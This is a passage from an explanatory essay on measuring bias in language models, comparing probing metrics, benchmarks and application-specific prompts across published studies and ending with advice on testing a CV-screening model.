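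The retraining test doesn't show how far compression on biographies can predict bias in such a filter, because the new layers relearned the original task. Van der Wal and colleagues argue that knowing a model's internal biases lets us form expectations about its behaviour in a new context, but that these expectations "still need to be tested" there.

A defender of matching could replace "the task that the model was trained on" with "the task that people will use it for". Measuring the reused model on comments would then fit the argument's purpose. But if the company fine-tunes the whole model, its representations will change again, so the company would have to repeat the measurement after fine-tuning.

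### Text that states a person's gender

Many biographies contain "she" or "he", and a model that represents this information isn't necessarily stereotyping anyone. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) distinguishes stereotypical gender signals, such as the idea that politics is for men and family is for women, from factual ones, which a model should keep. For example, a chatbot should remember which pronouns a user has asked for. Compression measured on biographies counts both kinds of signal.

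This objection counts against matching because the WinoBias procedure for coreference systems, which uses masked pronouns and stereotype labels, avoids the problem and comes closer to what most people mean by bias. In the dataset swap, a researcher may therefore have to choose between text that is more relevant to the trained task and a measure that better fits the concept of bias.

For an occupation classifier, one can reply that the final vector is used only to predict an occupation, so it doesn't need to encode gender, and compression would therefore measure unnecessary gender information. But unnecessary information isn't always harmful. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, classifiers that were given each person's gender were fairer than classifiers without debiasing. The reply also doesn't work for models that resolve pronouns or write text, because those tasks require representing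 gender.

Masking names and pronouns in the biographies before probing is a better solution. The text would still come from the task, but the probe would have to infer gender from the remaining text. Some factual clues would remain, such as attendance at a women's college, so the score would not measure stereotypes alone. But masking would remove the most obvious cause of a high score other than bias.

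### Matching and comparability

Matching the dataset to the trained task makes it difficult to compare models trained on different tasks, because compression values from different texts and labels aren't directly comparable.

Orgad and Belinkov end their paper with five guidelines for measuring gender bias, and matching isn't one of them. The most relevant is to hold either the metric or the dataset fixed, for example by computing one metric on several datasets. They also advise researchers to

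- focus on extrinsic metrics, and collect more datasets that support them,
- reduce noise from the composition of a dataset, for example by balancing or anonymising it,
- use many metrics or justify the choice of a few, and
- explain what harm each metric measures.

Researchers can match the dataset to the task and still use a fixed metric. They can also use the same dataset to compare models trained for the same task, such as the forty occupation classifiers, but matching requires different datasets for different tasks. Balancing and anonymising task data make it less like the text the model will process in use. The probe in the occupation experiment used balanced biographies, so the match was not exact.

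Tests of model outputs have since supported the advice to change one thing at a time. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, argue that bias benchmarks often differ in content, question format, prompt and metric at once, so nobody can tell why their results disagree. They rewrote existing benchmarks to vary these features separately. In one format, the question covers a single option ("Should the school hire Mary?"), and in the other, the model must choose between two (Mary or James). They score the results with a parity gap, the difference between how often the model favours each option. The gap is 0 for equal treatment and 1 or −1 for a complete preference.

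On RedditBias, a benchmark of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, Qwen2.5-32B was instructed to reason step by step and had a gender parity gap of 0.74 when it had to choose between two sentences. When it judged them separately, the gap was about 0.02 in size. Without the instruction, the two gaps were similar in size, at 0.17 and about 0.15. A comparison that changed the format and the instruction together could not have shown that the effect of the format depended on the instruction.

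The same criticism applies to the swap from biographies to WinoBias, which probably changed several features of the measurement besides the text. The drop in R² shows that the combined changes matter, but not that the dataset's relationship to the trained task caused the drop.

But fixing the dataset doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten output-based tests of occupational gender bias on ten large models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but they disagreed on which models were more biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random rankings would average 0.12. When the researchers added six weaker models, several of the tests became more reliable, but agreement remained at chance level. The researchers concluded that the tests probably measure different things.

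Testing models on a common dataset makes their scores comparable, but the comparison may have little to do with the intended use. On WinoBias, for example, Mistral Large leaned strongly towards male stereotypes (0.83) and Qwen3-235B only slightly (0.18). When the two models had to choose between equally qualified job candidates, Mistral Large had no overall preference (0.00), but Qwen3-235B strongly favoured women (−0.83). The hiring test had only 12 items, so the individual scores are uncertain. Still, an employer who picked the model with the lower WinoBias score could end up with the one that is more biased in hiring.

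Researchers can reduce the conflict by using a task's own data to judge a model for that task and a common dataset to compare models across tasks. They should not expect the score on the common dataset to replace the score on the task's data.

### What a correlation can justify

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) helps clarify what the evidence for matching does and does not establish. It distinguishes seven aspects of validity, the extent to which a measurement is meaningful and useful. The correlation between compression and biased behaviour concerns predictive validity, which is whether a measurement predicts other relevant properties that were not part of the procedure used to obtain it.

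Compression partly meets this condition. It doesn't use the classifier's predictions or the correct occupations, so its relationship with the extrinsic metrics doesn't hold by definition. But compression and the extrinsic metrics use the same biographies and gender labels. The evidence would be stronger if a probe on one dataset predicted bias on another.

The values of R² can be turned into estimates of how useful the prediction is. Knowing a classifier's compression reduces the typical error in predicting its extrinsic score by 1 − √(1 − R²). If both scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution and rise together, the probability that the classifier with the higher compression also has the higher extrinsic score is

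½ + arcsin(√R²) ÷ π.

The table applies these formulas to four of the results for RoBERTa on biographies.

| Extrinsic metric | R² | Reduction in prediction error | Chance of ranking two classifiers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap, after retraining | 0.567 | 34% | 77% |
| True positive rate gaps (sum), after retraining | 0.449 | 26% | 73% |
| Sufficiency gap, before retraining | 0.202 | 11% | 65% |
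| True positive rate gaps (sum), before retraining | 0.049 | 2% | 57% |

A coin toss would rank two classifiers correctly 50% of the time. Orgad and colleagues advise that when comparing two models, lower compression "provides confidence" that a model is less biased. That confidence should be slight for a classifier as first trained. These percentages are rough, because the classifiers fall into four groups and don't really follow a normal distribution.

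Jacobs and Wallach stress that predictive validity is mainly about usefulness, not meaning. In their healthcare example, some US hospitals chose patients for extra care using a model that treated future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. A score can predict costs accurately and still measure need poorly. Similarly, compression could predict gaps between women and men without measuring prejudice in the model.

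Agreement between two metrics also can't expose a mistake they share. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores for the risk of reoffending would probably correlate if both treated arrests as crimes, which would hide the fact that people are sometimes arrested for things they didn't do. Compression and the extrinsic metrics for biographies both divide people into women and men by their pronouns, so they can't detect unfair treatment of people who fit neither category, however well the two agree.

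The correlation can justify only ranking in cases like those in the experiment, which used RoBERTa occupation classifiers with these kinds of debiasing on biographies from this dataset. The weaker results for DeBERTa suggest that a developer who changes the model, the task or the source of the text would have to check the relationship again.

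## Which data should be used for a model with no single trained task?

An occupation classifier has one trained task, so it is fairly clear which text matches it. Most language models in use today have no such task because developers train them to follow all kinds of instructions. The prompt, which is the text a user or an application gives the model, determines whether it summarises a meeting or screens CVs. These models' training data covers so many subjects that almost any English text could count as a match, so Orgad and Belinkov's advice to stay close to the trained task no longer determines which dataset to use.

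For a model with no single trained task, the nearest equivalent to task data is the prompts that a particular application will send to the model. Measuring on those prompts keeps the purpose of the advice to measure on the trained task, which is to measure bias where it could affect someone. However, Orgad and Belinkov tested that advice only on fine-tuned classifiers.

With prompted models, researchers also often lack the representations that an intrinsic metric in the narrow sense needs. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its answers, sometimes with the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The studies below calculate bias scores from answers or next-word probabilities, and several call the probability-based scores intrinsic. They provide evidence about how the choice of text affects bias scores, but they don't test how a metric like compression would behave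 in a chatbot.

### Standard tests and realistic uses

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether standard tests can identify the least biased model for realistic uses. They compared chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM.

The standard tests used word probabilities. One gave the model a WinoBias sentence, asked who the pronoun referred to, and compared the probabilities of the two professions. Another gave it fragments such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "boy") and, separately, of female ones.

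In the realistic uses, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. For each use and each of 40 occupations, the Llama models wrote 30 texts and the Flan-PaLM models 64. A text counted as male or female according to the majority of its pronouns.

If p(m) and p(f) are the shares of male and female texts for an occupation, then

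- skew is the average of p(m) − p(f),
- neutrality is the average of |p(m) − p(f)|, so a higher score means less neutral, and
- stereotype is the average share of texts that fit the occupation's stereotype minus the share that contradict it.

If 90% of a model's stories about carpenters are about boys and 90% of its stories about nurses are about girls, the skew is 0 because the gender differences for the two occupations cancel out, but neutrality and stereotype are both 0.8. For the standard tests, Lum and colleagues computed the stereotype score from the WinoBias probabilities and the skew and neutrality scores from the fragments.

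The Llama model with 13 billion parameters was the least biased of the three Llama models on all three standard scores. In the realistic uses, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons: neutrality in the English lessons and skew in the bedtime stories. Choosing at random among the three models would identify the least biased one in three of the nine comparisons on average. Lum and colleagues describe a similar pattern for Flan-PaLM.

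This evidence is limited because the nine comparisons all involve the same three models. However, with 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of the skew is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so random variation between texts could reorder only models that were nearly tied.

The realistic uses also agreed little with each other. The model that writes the least biased bedtime stories may not write the least biased user profiles, so replacing WinoBias with bedtime stories alone is not enough, and each use needs its own test. Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts, because Lum and colleagues wrote only one for each use, and rewording alone can change a bias score considerably. Testing several prompts per use would show whether two uses differ more than two wordings of the same use.

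### Five sets of prompts

Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, proposes evaluating a combination of a model and a population of prompts, instead of a model alone. To show why, Bouchard tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5 on five sets of prompts, reading only their answers:

- 1,000 unfinished sentences that are likely to draw a toxic continuation
- 1,000 harmless unfinished sentences
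- 1,000 conversations to summarise
- 96 stereotypical statements about gender, with a request to agree or disagree
- 78 pairs of openings that differ only in gender, such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as"

Each model gave about 25,000 answers per set, and separate classifiers checked them for toxicity and stereotypes. Bouchard also swapped the gendered words in the prompts and compared the answers to the original and swapped versions, using the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with one column for GPT-4o-mini.

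| Prompts | Toxic answers | Stereotyped answers | Similarity after gender swap | Stereotyped answers, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences likely to turn toxic | 18.1% | 8.2% | 0.61 | 10.2% |
| Harmless sentences | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.64 | 2.8% |
| Conversations to summarise | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.90 | 5.6% |
| Stereotypical statements | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.65 | 23.0% |
| Paired openings | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.57 | 2.5% |

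A company that wanted to use GPT-4o to summarise conversations would greatly overestimate the model's toxicity if it tested it on sentences likely to turn toxic. If it tested on harmless sentences instead, it would underestimate the share of stereotyped answers by a factor of three.

The ranking of the two OpenAI models also changes with the dataset. On the stereotypical statements, GPT-4o-mini gave about twice as many stereotyped answers as GPT-4o. On the summaries it gave fewer, and on the paired openings only a third as many. For someone choosing a model, this matters more than changes in the size of the scores, because a benchmark that exaggerated every model's bias equally would still rank the models correctly.

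Bouchard concludes that scores consistently vary more between prompt sets than between models, but the published numbers include exceptions. On the sentences likely to turn toxic, the share of toxic answers ranged from 18.1% for GPT-4o to 64.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That range is much wider than GPT-4o's range across the five prompt sets, so the choice of model matters a great deal for this kind of prompt.

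The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. There are many ways to finish "The man should work as", and two answers to that prompt could easily differ as much as the answers about a man and a woman do. A summary has to follow the conversation, which leaves less room for differences of any kind. Comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt would show how much of the difference comes from gender.

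The large number of answers can also give a false impression of precision. The 25,000 answers to the stereotypical statements come from only 96 prompts, each repeated about 260 times. They measure a model's responses to those 96 statements precisely, but are a much less precise guide to how it would respond to other statements of the same kind. All five sets are research datasets, so they illustrate how much results can vary between uses but don't measure any real application.

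### Prompts that look like a bias test

Benchmark text may also be unrepresentative because it resembles a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examined which pronouns six open models associate with physical descriptions such as "long hair" or "a moustache", using both word probabilities and the models' choices. The models ranged from about 7 to 32 billion parameters and included Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5.

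They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an explicit instruction or question. One neutral prompt begins "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the description. The version that mentions gender replaces "word" with "gendered pronoun". To compare two versions, they calculated the distance between the resulting pronoun probabilities,

distance = ½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|,

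where g is "he", "she" or "they". If the probabilities change from 60%, 20% and 20% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, which means that 30% of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another.

For most models, the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect (around 0.6) than adding an instruction, although it had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that looked more like a gender bias test consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the change for "she" fell in between. Only 1.5% of the continuations with a singular "they" went on to state a gender.

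Gao and Kreiss also reworded two published bias tests to make gender more prominent. The scores changed significantly, and some of the biases reversed direction.

Gao and Kreiss point out that text that discusses gender explicitly may have different pronoun patterns in the training data, and models reproduce those patterns. These results could therefore arise without the models detecting that they are being tested. Some of the measured change may also be an artefact. A pronoun is an odd answer to a question about which word comes to mind, so the neutral version compares probabilities that may all be tiny. In the word association task, the models chose so few pronouns that Gao and Kreiss had to leave the task out of their comparison of probabilities and choices, which supports this concern.

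A model that uses "they" in a benchmark may use "he" when someone asks for an ordinary story. Testers can avoid this problem by using prompts from the model's intended use, as long as they don't add a question about gender or fairness that would never come up in the application.

### Three methods, three rankings

Fixing the subject of a test is not enough to make its results agree with those of other tests. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five models for bias about gender and nationality, using the same list of nationalities throughout. The models were Flan-T5-XL, Granite 3 8B, Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All three methods read answers:

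- BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about two people, where the score is the share of correct answers. In some questions the text contains the answer, and in others the correct response is that nobody can tell.
- About 350 provocative questions per category, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", with Llama 3.1 70B as a judge that rated the answers for bias.
- About 300 prompts built from templates, where the score depends on how much the sentiment of the answers differs between groups.

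For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ but second on the judge's scores and third on sentiment. Mistral Large did well only on BBQ. For gender, Flan-T5-XL ranked best on the judge's scores and worst on sentiment.

The answers help explain these reversals. In one BBQ question, a British guest has been rude at a party, and the correct answer to "Who is a rude guest?" is the British friend. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer, which lowered its score, but refusing to call someone rude after a single incident is little evidence of prejudice against a nationality. The judge also gave some odd scores. For a question about why men are obsessed with sports, it gave 7 out of 10 to Flan-T5's "They are competitive" and 5 out of 10 to a longer Llama answer about historical and social causes. Only the longer answer counted as biased under the threshold that Berrayana and colleagues used.

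They present the result as a disagreement between evaluation methods, but each method also used its own prompts. The text and the metric therefore changed together, the same problem as in the older comparisons between CEAT and compression. Applying the judge and the sentiment classifier to the same answers would separate the effect of the metric from that of the text. Until someone does this, a tester who has chosen suitable prompts still can't assume that every popular scoring method is suitable.

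### Does underlying bias predict behaviour under prompting?

Testing a model separately for every use takes a lot of work. Measuring its underlying bias once and predicting its behaviour from that would take much less, but the findings of three recent studies seem to conflict on whether this works.

#### The same sentences with a different question

The strongest case for prediction comes from Sivakumar and colleagues, who found a correlation of at least 0.94 between word probabilities and the answers to a multiple-choice question about the same WinoBias sentences. For both, they measured how much more often the model selected a profession with "he" than with "she".

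The text, professions and metric stayed the same, so this is about as close a match as possible. A high correlation means that the model associates the same professions with men in both measurements. It reveals little about the size of the bias, because the correlation would still be 1 if one measurement found half as much bias as the other for every profession. In one experiment, Sivakumar and colleagues put 100 anti-stereotypical examples in the prompt for Llama 3 8B, with more examples for the professions on which it was most biased. The average bias fell from 28 to 15 percentage points, but the correlation stayed above 0.9.

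Nor do these correlations show which model is the least biased, since each one compares professions within a single model. Ranking the four models by word probabilities, from least to most biased, gives Llama 3 70B (22 points), Falcon 40B (29), Mistral 7B (34) and Llama 3 8B (37). When the prompt included a few examples, Llama 3 70B was still the least biased at 11 points, but Llama 3 8B moved from last place to second. (The published results without examples are identical for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used for this comparison.)

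When Sivakumar and colleagues added a statement to the prompt that contradicted the stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation became negative in three of the four models (−0.56 to −0.80) but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon 40B. An application's standing instructions can therefore matter as much as the model's underlying bias, which is a good reason to include them in the test.

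For other groups, the questions came from BBQ. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality, so the near-perfect result for gender and professions doesn't hold for every kind of bias.

#### Removing the stereotype first

A correlation can't show whether reducing a model's underlying bias would make its decisions fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* by changing the models. They measured underlying bias in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini by comparing word probabilities, such as those of "women" and "men" as answers to "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?"

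They then trained the models further to make the stereotypical answer less likely and the other answer more likely. An extra term in the training objective penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities,

(p(stereotypical) − p(anti-stereotypical))²,

and another keeps the model close to its original behaviour on unrelated questions. The penalty was important. Without it, Gemma gave nearly all the probability to the anti-stereotypical answer, which replaced one bias with its opposite.

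Next, the models made yes-or-no predictions about people in three datasets, on employment, income and credit risk. In one set-up, the researchers trained a simple classifier to make the predictions from the model's representations. In the other, they fine-tuned the model itself. The table shows the fine-tuned models' results for income, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The result before each arrow is for the original model, and the result after it is for the model with the stereotype removed.

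| Model | Gap between the two word probabilities | Gender gap in positive predictions | Gender gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

Across both set-ups, all three datasets and three fairness metrics, 47 of the 54 gaps became smaller, so the training seems to have had a real effect on decisions, though the effect was small. The gap between the word probabilities shrank by 85% or more, but the gap in positive predictions, averaged over all models, datasets and set-ups, fell only from 0.153 to 0.145, about 5%. This agrees with Steed and colleagues' finding for RoBERTa that the fine-tuning data largely determines a classifier's bias.

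Further training on any subject might also change later decisions slightly. A control model with the same amount of training on unrelated questions would show how much of the improvement came from removing the stereotype.

#### Surnames and decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) reports almost no connection between association and behaviour. The study is about social class in Chile, where some surnames are common among the elite. It tested eight models with 1,032 prompts each and used only their answers.

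The researcher measured association by asking each model to divide 100 points among possible outcomes for a person with a given surname, such as having attended a more or less prestigious university. To measure decisions, the researcher had the models score 192 invented applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each application appeared with both an elite surname and a common one, so any consistent difference in score had to come from the name.

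| Model | Extra points for high status with an elite surname | Extra decision score with an elite surname (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

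The two models with the strongest associations hardly favoured elite surnames, while the largest advantage came from a model with one of the weakest associations. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the advantage was 0.201 (p = 0.633). A rough 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The decisions also barely depended on the surname in any model, which left very little to predict. There is better evidence that a strong association can exist without a noticeable effect on decisions. For five of the models, the data were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

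#### When a stereotype has room to matter

The three results are compatible given how much the prompt leaves the model to infer. The applications in the surname study contained four kinds of relevant evidence, usually with explicit instructions on how to weigh them. In half of the WinoBias sentences, the grammar fits both professions, so the model has to infer the answer from the situation. Sivakumar and colleagues found much more bias in those sentences than in the ones whose grammar determines the answer. The classifiers in the unlearning study could learn from thousands of labelled records, which reduced the need to rely on the model's earlier associations with women and men.

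Underlying bias is therefore most likely to predict a model's behaviour when it is measured on the same subject the model is used for and the prompts contain little clear evidence for the answer. This is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways, including the kind of bias and the age of the models. An experiment could test it directly by gradually removing evidence from the same set of job applications.

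### Reading the model as the application does

Suitable prompts can still give a misleading result if the tester measures an output that the application ignores. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) examines this problem in decision models, which are built to choose between options so that other software can act on the choice. The study covers the commercial model Jev 1.14 and five open models, using both the probabilities of the options and the top answers.

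The top answers often showed a larger bias than the probabilities. When asked to guess whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child had written a phrase that contained no clue, one of the models, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named one of the two. An option with a small lead in every case is the top answer every time, so software that acts on the top answer turns a slight preference into a nearly constant choice. Gao and Kreiss likewise found that choices changed more with the wording than probabilities did.

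The answer options also affected the result. Clef-flash answered "girl" in 85% of cases when it had to choose a gender, but it chose "can't tell" for every phrase when that was an option. If the real application doesn't force a choice, a test that does could show a large bias that users would never encounter.

Havinga also gave the models 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, and varied only the person's age, race and gender. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men, though the average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. Replacing a man with a woman changed between 1% and 3.5% of the top answers. Jev was one of the five, yet it correctly answered "unknown" to all 570 BBQ questions about gender that didn't give enough evidence for an answer. Someone who relied on BBQ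 would therefore have missed the small gender difference in Jev's decisions.

Makers of decision models advise customers to act only on answers above a certain confidence. Whether this helps depends on the text. In the decisions about people, almost every pair of answers that changed with gender included at least one below the threshold, so the software would not have acted on that answer. Among the BBQ answers in which the model granite-switch named a person, the threshold removed many stereotyped answers but a larger proportion of the others, so the stereotyped share rose from 76% to 85%.

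### What a tester can do

A company that plans to screen CVs with a prompted model can start with a random sample of real applications and process them exactly as its software would, with the same standing instructions, answer options and any confidence threshold. It can then repeat the test with the gender changed in each CV and count how many decisions change and in which direction. Where the correct decisions are known, it can also compare error rates between genders, as in the earlier experiments on biographies.

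The sample needs to be large. If changing the gender alters 2% of decisions, 500 pairs will produce only about ten changes. Even if eight of the ten favoured the same gender, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. With 3,000 pairs there would be about sixty changes, and the same proportion, 48 to 12, would be very strong evidence of a consistent preference. Word probabilities, where available, can reveal such a preference with fewer prompts, but the company should report them separately from the decisions.

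The right metric depends on the possible harm. If a system's purpose is to offer treatment, Bouchard recommends comparing how often it misses women and men who need help. If its purpose is to penalise, the recommended comparison is how often it wrongly flags women and men. Identical answers for women and men are a sensible goal for career advice, but not for advice on screening for cancers that affect only one sex.

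Results from a company's own prompts can't be compared with another company's, so it is useful to also test the model on one fixed public dataset, with the same wording, options and scoring each time. This also helps to detect changes in the model. Customers who used the name "jev-latest" received version 1.14 in place of 1.13 without changing their software. Havinga found that, for phrases with no clue to the writer's gender, the share of "non-binary" answers dropped from 66% in version 1.13 to 47% in version 1.14. After such an update, the company should repeat the tests on both its own prompts and the public dataset.

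The two results belong side by side in the report, each with its prompts, the model version and the share of questions the model declined to answer. Averaging them would hide the cases that matter most, such as Jev, which showed no clear bias on BBQ but slightly favored women in decisions.

Nobody knows in advance what people will ask a public chatbot. A tester can start with several likely uses, but the sample will miss some of what people ask. Bouchard suggests monitoring the answers after release, with classifiers that flag toxic or stereotyped text for a person to review. The tester can then take prompts for the next round of tests from the flagged conversations, but should add a random sample of unflagged ones, because testing only known failures would exaggerate how often the chatbot goes wrong.
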